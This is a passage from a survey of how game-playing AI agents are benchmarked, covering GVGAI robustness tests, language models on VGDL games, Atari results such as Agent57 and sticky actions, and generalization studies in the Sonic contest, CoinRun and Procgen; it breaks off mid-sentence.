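In *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues altered the framework to find out how much the entries relied on it. They tested the four winners from 2014 and 2015 and two of the organizers' sample programs. One sample program used a newer version of its tree search that stored actions rather than states. The other evolved short sequences of moves through mutation and selection.

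Each program played four games 500 times: Aliens, Butterflies, Sheriff and Seaquest. All four involve chance and award points in small steps, and the programs usually won three of them. The researchers then changed the conditions in five ways. They took away a point for every action, or shrank simulated rewards by 10% for each step into the future. In the other three settings, an action had a 25% chance of turning into a different, random one. This happened in both the game and the simulator, in the game only, or in the simulator only. The table gives average win rates, with contest ranks in brackets:

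| Program | Normal | Action penalty | Shrinking rewards | Noise in both | Noise in game only | Noise in simulator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 89% (1) | 89% (2) | 81% (1) | 50% (6) | 40% (4) | 64% (2) |
| YBCRIBER | 89% (2) | 95% (1) | 56% (6) | 49% (3) | 47% (2) | 77% (3) |
| Return42 | 82% (3) | 71% (5) | 56% (5) | 51% (2) | 34% (5) | 38% (6) |
| YOLOBOT | 73% (4) | 73% (3) | 64% (4) | 54% (5) | 50% (3) | 64% (4) |
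| Sample tree search | 82% (4) | 83% (4) | 87% (2) | 75% (1) | 69% (1) | 83% (1) |
| Sample evolution | 78% (6) | 80% (6) | 81% (3) | 54% (4) | 42% (6) | 57% (5) |

With noise in both the game and the simulator, OLETS fell from first to last, though the bottom four programs were within three ranking points of one another. The sample tree search, which had tied for fourth under normal conditions, came first in all three noisy settings. With noise in both places, its win rate fell by about 8 percentage points, while every other program's fell by at least 19.

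Pérez-Liébana and colleagues conclude that programs that judged positions simply, using only the score and the result, handled noise better. The sample evolution program judged positions the same way and still fell a long way, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation. Entries that included best-first search handled the noise badly, probably because a careful plan is of little use once a quarter of its moves go wrong. All six programs did worse with noise only in the game than with noise only in the simulator.

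The developers of the winning entries assumed that the avatar would carry out every command, because it did so in every game of the contest. The secret games could not expose this assumption because it held in them too. However, the study covers only four games, and it provides little evidence about YOLOBOT's ability to choose a method. All four games were unpredictable from the start, so the right choice never changed.

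The choice of game affected results as much as noise did. Under normal conditions, YOLOBOT won every play of Aliens but only 1 of 500 plays of Seaquest, a submarine game that had been public since the end of the 2014 contest.

### Language models on the same games

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested large language models, which had not been engineered for VGDL, on text versions of the contest's games. At each step, a model received a map made of text characters, the avatar's position, the available actions and the rules in plain English, and replied with an action. It had no simulator and, in the main test, no memory of earlier steps. Programs in the original contest had a simulator but were not given the rules.

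GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, won about 10% of its plays across 118 games and never won on 477 of the 540 levels. Li and colleagues then ran nine models on six of the games, with 25 plays of each game, and compared them with older programs. The last column averages the six win rates for a selection of them:

| Player | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | RealSokoban | Sokoban | Zelda | Average |
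|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 80% | 0% | 96% | 4% | 68% | 76% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 52% | 72% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28% | 0% | 60% | 24% | 56% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| OLETS | 100% | 56% | 68% | 0% | 24% | 76% | 54% |
| Sample tree search | 100% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 24% | 32% |

Li and colleagues describe the search programs as the strongest group overall, but on these averages the best language model, Gemini-3-flash, is level with the 2014 champion, OLETS. OLETS was better at shooting aliens and at Boulderdash, where the player digs through large levels while avoiding falling rocks and fast enemies, while Gemini-3-flash was much better at the box-pushing puzzles that the framework generates. Almost every system failed at the human-designed puzzles in RealSokoban.

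No language model won a game of Boulderdash. The models often misread distances on the map or walked repeatedly into a wall between them and a key. In games they lost, they bumped into walls for an average of 137 steps in a row, compared with 14 in games they won. Some models also lost track of their avatar when it picked up a key and its symbol changed. Giving the models a history of earlier steps made no statistically significant difference. All nine models are well behind the best of late 2026, so these failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

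A newer test also withheld the rules. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before acting, on 12 VGDL games. The models received only colors, positions, the score and what they were carrying, the same information as the study's 32 human players. The models also had access to their full history of observations, actions and reasoning. Their instructions described in general terms how such games work and gave hints about discovering rules.

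The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65% of the levels and the weakest solved 11%, while the human players solved 75%. The human and model scores are only loosely comparable because people had one minute per level, while models had a step limit. The strongest models approached human performance in Zelda and Bait, which involve simple collecting and avoiding, but were far behind in Lemmings, where the player has to guide other characters. After solving a level once, models also tended to need more steps than people to win it again. Some replayed their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one.

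Botos and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning system that trained separately on each level, which solved 28%, and EMPA, which solved 64%. EMPA is a program that infers a game's rules by weighing hypotheses and then uses those rules to plan. Its developers had built in a simulator and VGDL's catalog of possible objects and interactions, so EMPA only had to determine which of the listed rules applied. DeepSeek V3.2 did equally well without that catalog. Its training data may have included material about VGDL or its games, since both have been public for years, but the researchers had replaced object names with colors, which would have made a remembered solution hard to apply.

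## The Atari benchmark: mastering 57 games one at a time

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets AI programs play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. These are the games Togelius criticized as a finite suite open to everyone. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) presented ALE in *The Arcade Learning Environment* as a test of general competence. They chose commercial games because these are varied, hold people's interest and were made by designers with no stake in any algorithm. A program receives a 160-by-210-pixel screen image, picks one of 18 joystick actions and gets changes in the score as its reward. Unlike the planning entries in the video game competition, a learning agent gets no list of objects and no simulator.

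When Bellemare and colleagues let two search methods use the console's emulator as a forward model, those methods did better than every learning agent on 49 of 55 games. In Asterix, UCT, the technique behind CadiaPlayer, averaged 290,700 points, while the best learner averaged 987. But UCT took about 15 seconds to choose each action, far too slow for live play.

### Five games for tuning, fifty for testing

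The original design separated tuning from testing. Researchers were meant to tune their algorithms on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and then run them on 50 others, ideally only once. To choose the 50, Bellemare and colleagues started with the 381 games listed on Wikipedia, kept the 123 that met conditions such as having a single-player mode, and picked at random from those.

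The researchers gave a simple learning algorithm five different ways of describing the game, one of which, DISCO, detected objects on the screen and sorted them into classes. In Asterix, a tuning game, DISCO scored 755 points and the other four scored between 860 and 987. In Zaxxon, a test game, it scored 70 and the others scored between 304 and 3,365. The tuning games alone would have made DISCO look only slightly weak, but across all 55 games it did significantly worse than the strongest method in 48 and significantly better in 5.

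Even in this design, the test games were new only to the method and its settings. The trained agent practiced each one 5,000 times before its evaluation. Anyone could run the test games, so only convention kept researchers from tuning on them. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that researchers applied the split inconsistently. Some chose their settings using the whole suite, and some even chose them separately for each game. Machado and colleagues recommended going back to the split, but the practice became even less common. Castro (2025) writes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that researchers usually tune and report results on the same games.

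### Agent57 and the human baseline

DeepMind's DQN (Deep Q-Network) made the benchmark famous in 2015. It used a neural network to estimate, from the pixels, how much reward each action would eventually bring, and it reached human-level scores in many of the games. Five years later, the best agents beat the human baseline on 51 or 52 of what had become a standard set of 57 games, but they often learned nothing on the rest. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before the first reward. In Skiing, each missed gate adds five seconds to the player's time, but the only reward comes at the bottom of the hill, so it is hard to tell which earlier move was the mistake.

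*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first single learning system to beat the baseline on all 57 games. The system gives itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learns 32 policies at once, which put different weight on novelty and count rewards over different time spans. Before each playthrough, a selector picks one policy using a formula related to CadiaPlayer's UCT that counts only recent scores. In Skiing, the selector quickly settled on a far-sighted policy. Setting an earlier agent to look that far ahead in every game had made its training very unstable.

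The comparison with people uses the human-normalized score, which puts random play at 0% and the human baseline at 100%:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Skiing, scores are negative because they count time. Random play averages −17,098.1, the human baseline is −4,336.9, and Agent57 scored −4,202.6:

(−4,202.6 + 17,098.1) / (−4,336.9 + 17,098.1) = 12,895.5 / 12,761.2 = 1.011, or about 101%

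MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns a model of each game and plans with it, scored −29,968.4, which works out at −101%. It had learned to ski much worse than a program pressing buttons at random. The usual summary figures conceal this:

| Measure over 57 games | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 51 |
| Mean score | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median score | 1,933% | 2,382% |
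| Mean, with each game limited to 0–100% | 100% | 89.9% |

MuZero has the higher mean and median, helped by results like its 27,469% in Beam Rider. Agent57 is ahead only on the measures that exclude extra points in games the agent has already mastered, which are the better measures of breadth.

"Above human" is a loose standard. The baseline comes from a games tester hired for the DQN study, and other people score differently. The beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues tested averaged 620 points in Asterix, compared with the baseline of 8,503. In Skiing, Agent57 beat the baseline by 134 points, much less than the reported spread of 608 between its runs. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also used the best average reached at any point in training, and Machado and colleagues had warned that choosing scores this way biases them upward. So Skiing is close to a tie, though Agent57 scored above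 180% in about nine-tenths of the games.

The result is evidence that the training method is general, but not that any single agent is, because the method trained a new network for each game, using the same settings. Training also required a huge amount of play. Agent57 passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, or about 41 years at 60 frames per second. Later methods need far less. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced a successor called MEME, which scored 41,049 points in Alien after 200 million frames, whereas Agent57 had scored only 3,094 after a billion. Castro notes that some agents now exceed human scores after less than two hours of play.

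Agent57's developers also knew every game in the test. They set out to improve play in the games that earlier agents had failed, and they measured each improvement on ten hard games from the same 57. The improvements weren't necessarily overfitting, since training the network on sequences of play twice as long greatly raised its score in Solaris and also helped in the other hard games. But because the developers held no games back, the study can't show how well their method would work on a new game.

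### Memorized sequences

Neither the original console nor the first version of ALE had a source of randomness, so each game always began in the same state, and the same joystick movements always led to the same result. An agent could therefore do well with an open-loop policy, a fixed list of actions that it carries out without looking at the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately crude program called the Brute. It records every sequence of actions it has tried and the points each one earned, then replays the best sequence so far, occasionally inserting a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games.

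Their remedy was "sticky actions". At each frame, there is a 25% chance that the console repeats the previous action and ignores the new one. Most agents hold each choice for four frames, so the chance that a choice never registers is only 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. This is a gentler disturbance than the random replacement of actions that Pérez-Liébana and colleagues used on the video game entries, but it is enough to throw a memorized sequence off course. Machado and colleagues trained each program for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions:

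| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN at Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, its scores fell almost to the level of random play in all five games. DQN's scores barely changed, evidently because it had learned to respond to what was on the screen.

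Instead of sticky actions, Agent57's evaluation used an older safeguard, a random wait of up to 30 steps before play begins. Machado and colleagues consider this too weak because the game remains predictable after the wait. DQN also learns from the screen, and its scores held steady under sticky actions, so it is unlikely that Agent57 was mostly replaying sequences, but Agent57's 57 wins don't rule that out.

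### The same game in another mode

Reacting to the screen doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned the game in the way a person would. Many Atari cartridges came with extra modes that changed the speed, the number of enemies or what the player could see. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used these as held-out tests. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games, and then had it play other modes without further training. For comparison, they also trained new agents from scratch in each of those modes. These are some of the results:

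| Change from the default mode | Score in default mode | Same agent in new mode | New agent trained in new mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: more and faster vehicles | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Breakout: bricks are hidden | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: shields move | 698.8 | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| H.E.R.O.: starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |

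In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. "Go up and avoid the cars" would work in every mode, but DQN doesn't seem to have learned that. Its score dropped by 15.6 points in a mode where some cars change speed. An agent trained in that mode scored only 1.5 points below the default result, so almost all of the drop came from a failure to transfer the skill. In another mode, DQN's score fell further, to 0.2. This is weaker evidence of failed transfer because even a new agent trained in that mode reached only 4.8, so most of the drop reflects a harder game.

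Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent at intervals during training. Its score in the default mode kept improving, but its score in the two modes with more and faster vehicles rose and then fell, which is a typical sign of overfitting. They reduced the overfitting with two standard remedies, randomly switching off parts of the network during training and penalizing large connection weights. Using both raised the score from 15.8 to 20.6 with variable car speeds and from 0.2 to 5.8 with more and faster vehicles, but lowered the score in Breakout from 43.4 to 31.0.

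The remedies helped more when the agent could keep learning. After another 50 million frames in the mode with more and faster vehicles, the agent trained with both remedies scored 25.4, while an agent trained only in that mode for 100 million frames scored 7.5. The first agent had learned something reusable about Freeway, though it couldn't apply that knowledge immediately.

### Games made easier

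A drop in score in a harder mode is always somewhat ambiguous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by making the games easier. It used HackAtari, a tool that changes a game while it runs by overwriting values in the console's memory. The tool had 50 variations on 16 games when *HackAtari* (2024) introduced it, and more than 224 variations on 33 games by the 2025 study.

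Some of the changes make the games almost trivial. In one version of Freeway the cars stand still, and one version of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and falling coconuts that can kill the player. One version of Space Invaders moves the shields one to three pixels to the right, which many people wouldn't notice.

In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents learned to rely on the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was. Maps of which pixels influenced the agent didn't reveal this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which are the objects an agent should attend to. In the altered game, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is heading for the agent, which removes the clue and should make the game no harder.

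Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games and about 30 variations of them. The agents used several well-known algorithms, including DQN and IMPALA, and most had trained for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play, with sticky actions on. Every type of agent scored significantly worse on the variations overall. IMPALA, which also used a more complex network, held up best among the agents that learn from pixels, and it still averaged above the human baseline on the altered games.

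The researchers then recruited about 130 people online to play 15 of the games and one variation of each, with at least eight players per game. The participants, who were not expert players, practiced the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes as a test, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. They did better on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games, and much better in 11. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. IMPALA's performance fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents did even worse.

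The human comparison makes it hard to blame the drops on difficulty, but it probably exaggerates the contrast between people and agents. Blüml and colleagues picked these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them and people seemed likely to cope. The participants also always played the variation last, when they had the most practice, although tiredness may have made them play worse. The study is good evidence that such failures exist in many games, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would fail after a randomly chosen change.

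Some agents in the study received a more human view of the game, a list of objects with their positions and colors instead of raw pixels. They handled color changes well, and one type, which chose its actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to how a game played still caused large drops.

The title's claim about human intelligence goes further than this evidence. In a footnote, Blüml and colleagues limit "intelligence" to adapting to simplifications of this kind, and the agents had never trained on a game in which the shortcut failed. Watching the opponent's paddle is a good strategy for an agent that will only ever play standard Pong. The tests do undermine the claim that a high Pong score shows skill at Pong in general, which is already much more modest than a claim about 57 games.

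### Fifty-seven games or five?

Running the full suite takes a lot of computation. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) looked for a small set of games that could replace it. They collected published results for 62 algorithms, put the scores on a logarithmic scale, and tested every eligible set of five games to see which best predicted an algorithm's median score over all 57. The best set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert.

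Predictions from those five games are typically within about 10% of the true median. The five games account for 98.4% of the variation between algorithms, and Name This Game alone accounts for 86.4%. The seven games in an early DQN paper account for only 75.6%, so the choice of games matters more than the number. For Agent57, the predicted median is 1,817%, compared with 1,975% in the published data that Aitchison and colleagues used. The predictions can still rank algorithms with close scores in the wrong order. They put Rainbow ahead of IQN, another DQN descendant, although the true medians were 227% for Rainbow and 237% for IQN.

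These correlations suggest that the suite's effective number of independent tasks is far below 57. An algorithm that does well on Phoenix and Battle Zone will usually do well on dozens of the other games, so its success on those others adds little evidence of breadth.

Yet *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Atari as having "very little overlap between two different games", since the player's character, the objects and the goals all change. The two findings are compatible because one is about trained agents and the other is about learning methods. A network trained on Phoenix would play Battle Zone badly, but a learning method that starts afresh on each game faces much the same problem every time, which is to find out from pixels which actions soon lead to points. The suite is therefore broader as a test of agents than as a test of methods,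 although researchers have mostly used it to test methods.

The five games also predict the median much better than they predict scores on individual games, where they explain about 72% of the variation. Adding five more games raises this to 80%. Games where most algorithms score no better than chance, such as those that need long exploration, do little to predict the median. Agent57's main advance was in games like these, and a median can't show it. The correlations may also partly reflect the algorithms in the sample, many of which derive from DQN. A very different kind of program might do well on an unusual mix of games.

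### Settings that suit the suite

The designers of a learning algorithm choose its settings, called hyperparameters, before training. These include how fast the network changes and how heavily it discounts distant rewards. Whiteson and colleagues had warned that designers could fit these settings to a test without meaning to. DQN's designers, for example, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would work for games with very different scoring. The agent therefore treats a reward of 1 point the same as one of 1,000. This works well enough in many Atari games, but it would be a poor choice where the size of a reward matters.

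Castro recounts a case where settings failed to carry over even within Atari. SimPLe's developers introduced Atari 100k, a short version of the benchmark that allows about two hours of play, and reported that SimPLe beat Rainbow on it. SimPLe was designed for two hours of play, while Rainbow's settings suited 38 days. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for the shorter training and found that it was significantly stronger.

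Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, used two agents developed for Atari 100k to examine systematically whether settings chosen on that benchmark still worked with more training data, and whether settings chosen for one agent suited the other. According to Castro, who took part in the study, the agents were quite sensitive to their settings, and both the sensitivity and the resulting rankings varied widely from game to game. The ranking of algorithms could also change with the length of training.

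One response is to make the choice of settings part of the test. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes comparing algorithms by how well a single setting works across a set of environments. To establish which of four algorithms were better, it ran each one 250 times for every environment and setting. Agent57 would meet the single-setting requirement, since it used the same settings in all 57 games. But settings chosen on those games may still suit them better than other games, and only testing on separate games could reveal that.

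Castro complains more broadly that researchers have concentrated on raising scores and neglected to find out why a method works. Comparing DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of the games, Castro found that the ranking could change dramatically with the subset. A single average may therefore reflect the choice of games as much as the algorithms. Castro recommends tuning on one set of games and comparing on another, as Bellemare and colleagues had proposed, and reporting results game by game.

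Castro nevertheless defends the suite. Reviewers know the games well, professional designers made them for people to enjoy, and other researchers can extend them, as HackAtari did. A shared, fixed suite also lets researchers check one laboratory's claims against another's. The correction to the SimPLe result and the exposure of the Brute both depended on this.

Even on the same games, scores were not always comparable. Some popular software packages end an episode when the player loses a life, while others end it only when the game is over, and this difference can greatly change an agent's score. Running all 57 games was also too expensive for most groups. Aitchison and colleagues found that, of 17 algorithms with complete results on a public leaderboard, only one came from outside Google or DeepMind.

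A fair comparison on Atari can show which method is better on Atari, but it doesn't by itself show whether the advantage carries over to other problems. Reinforcement learning has had a growing number of practical successes, but Castro observes that most, if not all, needed a team of specialists to make the methods work.

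## Learning on many levels: video game contests, CoinRun and Procgen

Researchers usually test an Atari agent on the same levels it trained on. To find out whether an agent has learned the game or only those levels, they can train it on N levels and then test it, without further training, on unseen levels of the same game. They repeat this with larger values of N and plot the training and test scores against N. The distance between the two curves is the generalization gap. If agents are memorizing levels, the gap should be wide when N is small and should narrow as N grows, because ten thousand levels are harder to memorize than a hundred.

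Some of the early contests for learning agents had only a handful of levels per game. Procedural generation lets researchers create as many levels as they like, because a program builds each one from random inputs instead of a person designing it by hand.

### A learning track without a simulator

In 2017 the General Video Game AI competition, whose planning contest gave every entry a simulator, added a track in which entries had to learn by playing. According to Liu's *Learning in GVGAI*, an entry had five minutes to practice on three levels of each of ten games, and then played two private levels of that game ten times each.

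The track drew four entries. The winner, kkunan, got 184 points on the test set, and a program that pressed buttons at random came second with 178. An entry called ercumentilhan did best on the training set but finished well behind the random player on the test set. YOLOBOT, which won four rounds of the planning contest, came last with 112 points. Its developers had tried to make up for the missing simulator with their own model of what happens when objects collide, but it did not work well. The best learners scored far below the best planners. In one game, the top planning program averaged 1,117 points and the top learner 35.

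Five minutes was probably too short to learn much, so these results are weak evidence of overfitting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (Rodriguez Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues, 2018) suggested that infrastructure problems may have kept strong entries away, and introduced a more convenient interface. The 2018 round used this interface and dropped the limit on training time. Developers got two levels of each of three games a month before the deadline, and the test used three new levels of each game.

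Only one group entered, with two programs. The better one officially ranked above the random player, but their scores were close. In a modified version of Aliens, the program averaged −0.7 points per level and the random player −0.1. Both averaged 2.3 in another game, and neither scored in the third. *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2020) concludes that even the best entries in this track did no better than random play.

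The organizers also ran DQN, the Atari agent, as a sample program. It scored 61.5 on a test level of the modified Aliens that closely resembled one of its training levels, and −1 and 0.3 on the other two test levels. Its average of about 20 points, taken alone, would have suggested moderate skill at the game.

### Generated levels and hand-made levels

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, used four of the contest's games to find out whether more levels would help. Each game came with five hand-made levels, and the researchers wrote programs that could generate practically unlimited new ones. In one version of the training, the difficulty rose slightly each time the agent won and fell each time it lost. These are some of the scores in Zelda, where the player has to collect a key and get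 through a door:

| Trained on | First hand-made level | Fifth hand-made level | Hard generated levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First level only | 6.97 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| First four levels | 6.95 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated levels of rising difficulty | 2.67 | 0.96 | 4.28 |
| Nothing (random play) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Maximum possible | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |

An agent trained on a single level played it nearly perfectly but did worse than random play on the fifth hand-made level. Training on an endless supply of generated levels made an agent much better at generated levels. However, it did worse on the fifth hand-made level than an agent trained on four hand-made levels. A single test level can't establish much, but results from the other games also suggest that agents can overfit to a level generator.

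In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents trained on levels of rising difficulty won 57% of the hard generated levels and none of the hand-made ones. Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain the failure. One hand-made level began with a river on the starting row, which the generator never produced, but the other four were fairly similar to some of the generated levels. Agents did much better in Solarfox, where they earned 63% of the available points on hard generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the hand-made ones.

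Balla and colleagues took the opposite approach and asked how far an agent could get with one or two training levels out of five. They trained three variants of a standard algorithm on four games. The table gives win rates for the plainest variant, with the levels it trained on in bold:

| Game | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | **97%** | **97%** | 22% | 0% | 3% |
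| Missile Command | **100%** | **100%** | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Zelda | **72%** | 0% | 0% | 0% | **77%** |
| Seaquest, first pair | **88%** | **82%** | 70% | 15% | 10% |
| Seaquest, second pair | **100%** | 100% | 100% | **100%** | 100% |

The 100% on the last level of Missile Command is meaningless, because that level has more cities than missiles and the player can't lose. Apart from that result, good play on the training levels mostly didn't carry over to other levels. The exception was Seaquest, where the choice of training levels made an enormous difference. In Seaquest the player rescues divers, and the fourth level releases them five times as often as the other levels do. Agents that had practiced on it learned to collect divers and kept doing so on other levels.

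That result slightly overstates how well the training worked. Balla and colleagues left out one of the three training runs behind it because the agent had failed to learn, and another variant of the algorithm won only 74% of the time after the same training. Still, training on two well-chosen levels clearly worked better than training on two poorly chosen ones, so N alone does not determine how well an agent generalizes.

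### The Sonic contest

OpenAI ran a larger contest in 2018 with the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, in which the player runs and jumps through long levels, mostly toward the right. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes the benchmark used in the contest. It had 58 levels from three Sonic games, with 11 held out for testing. The test levels mostly reused scenery and objects from the training levels in new layouts. A player could earn 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed.

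Agents could keep learning during the test. Each got a million steps on every test level, about 18 hours of play, and its score was its average over the whole period. The benchmark therefore measures how much earlier practice speeds up learning on a new level. Nichol and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, Rainbow and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), with and without earlier practice:

| Player | Without earlier practice | After practice on the training levels |
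|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 | 3,128 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 2,969 |
| JERK | 1,904 | not tested |
| People | not tested | 7,438 |

Earlier practice doubled PPO's score but barely helped Rainbow. After about 50 million steps, PPO kept improving on the training levels but got no better at learning the test levels. JERK, a simple script that doesn't use the screen image, scored higher than PPO did with no earlier practice. It mostly runs right, jumps at random and replays whatever worked best. The four people in the study scored far higher than every algorithm after two hours on the training levels and one hour on each test level.

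OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) invited outsiders to do better, and 229 teams submitted programs. During the contest, teams could see their scores and watch videos of their agents on five test levels. This made it easy to overfit to those levels, so OpenAI tested the top ten teams on 11 new levels made by skilled designers. The ranking changed only a little. Dharmaraja led before the final test and won it with 4,692 points out of 10,000, while OpenAI's pretrained PPO agent scored 4,070.

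The winner and the third-placed team both built on PPO and trained it on related levels beforehand. The runner-up scored 4,446 with a version of Rainbow trained from scratch, and reported that earlier training had made it worse. Training on related levels therefore helped some algorithms but was not essential to a high rank.

The human score of 7,438 comes from the original test levels, so it isn't directly comparable with the contest results. OpenAI's pre-trained PPO agent scored almost a thousand points more on the contest levels than on the original ones, which suggests that the contest levels were easier for algorithms. If so, the gap between the winners and people was larger than the difference in their scores.

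OpenAI took the results as a sign that contestants could not cheat their way through the benchmark, since the winners used general learning methods rather than tricks specific to Sonic. Dharmaraja had tried some Sonic-specific ideas without success. But much of the leading teams' work was careful tuning, and the contest did not test whether their improvements would help in other games.

### Reading the gap in CoinRun

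Forty-seven training levels are too few to show where the gap closes. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a simpler game that could generate as many levels as they needed. The player starts at the far left of a level, dodges enemies and pits, and collects a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

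The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply that came to about two million. Every agent got the same total amount of practice, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times. They also compared a small neural network, of the kind DQN used on Atari, with a deeper one. The table shows the percentage of levels each network solved:

| Training levels | Small: training | Small: new levels | Deeper: training | Deeper: new levels |
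|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 97.82 | 90.92 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

With 500 training levels, the deeper network had a gap of 99.16 − 80.25 = 18.91 percentage points. With 16,000 levels, the gap was 98.04 − 97.77 = 0.27 points, which is smaller than the variation between repeats. The gap had already fallen to 1.83 points at 4,000 levels.

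The small network's gap fell from 32.66 points with 100 levels to 1.66 with 16,000, but about a third of that narrowing came from worse play on the training levels. Its score on new levels was still ten points below the deeper network's, which illustrates why Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at the test score first.

The larger network generalized better, although one might expect it to memorize more. An even larger network did better still, but the gain was smaller. With 500 training levels, several standard precautions against overfitting also helped, including the two that Farebrother and colleagues tried on Atari (penalizing large weights and randomly switching off parts of the network) and covering parts of the screen with colored rectangles. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these. Combining several precautions was only slightly better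 than using one, probably because they address much the same problem.

The number of levels needed varied with the game. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents to find their way through random mazes while seeing only the nearby squares. With 16,000 mazes, agents solved 99% of the training mazes and 87% of new ones. The gap shrank to about one percentage point with 64,000 mazes and disappeared with 128,000.

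### Sixteen games in Procgen

CoinRun became the first of 16 games in the Procgen benchmark. The others include mazes, a space shooter, and games similar to Pac-Man and Frogger. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained separate agents on each game, using training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones.

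In many of the games, scores on the training levels eventually rose as the researchers added more levels. This would be surprising if agents were only memorizing, since more levels should be harder to memorize. Cobbe and colleagues think a large set of levels works as a natural curriculum, in which skills from the easy levels help with the harder ones. Larger networks again did better on new levels, while the small Atari-style network almost completely failed to learn. In a few games, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels was small only because agents did badly on both.

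In the same study, the researchers imitated Atari games by giving the agent levels in a fixed order and letting it advance only when it completed a level. In most games the agent became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be making good progress. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that it had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general.

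PPO with settings tuned on Procgen got competitive scores on Atari without much adjustment. Settings carried over less well from Atari to Procgen. Rainbow's default settings had worked well on Atari, but with them it learned hardly anything on Procgen until the researchers changed how it trained.

A contest in 2020 went a step further by holding back whole games. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, describe how teams submitted training code, which the organizers ran on the 16 public games and four secret ones. On each game, the code trained a new agent on 200 levels, and the organizers tested that agent on 1,000 levels drawn at random. In a separate ranking, agents could train on unlimited levels. Scores ran from 0, roughly what an agent can achieve without seeing the screen, to 1, roughly the best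 possible:

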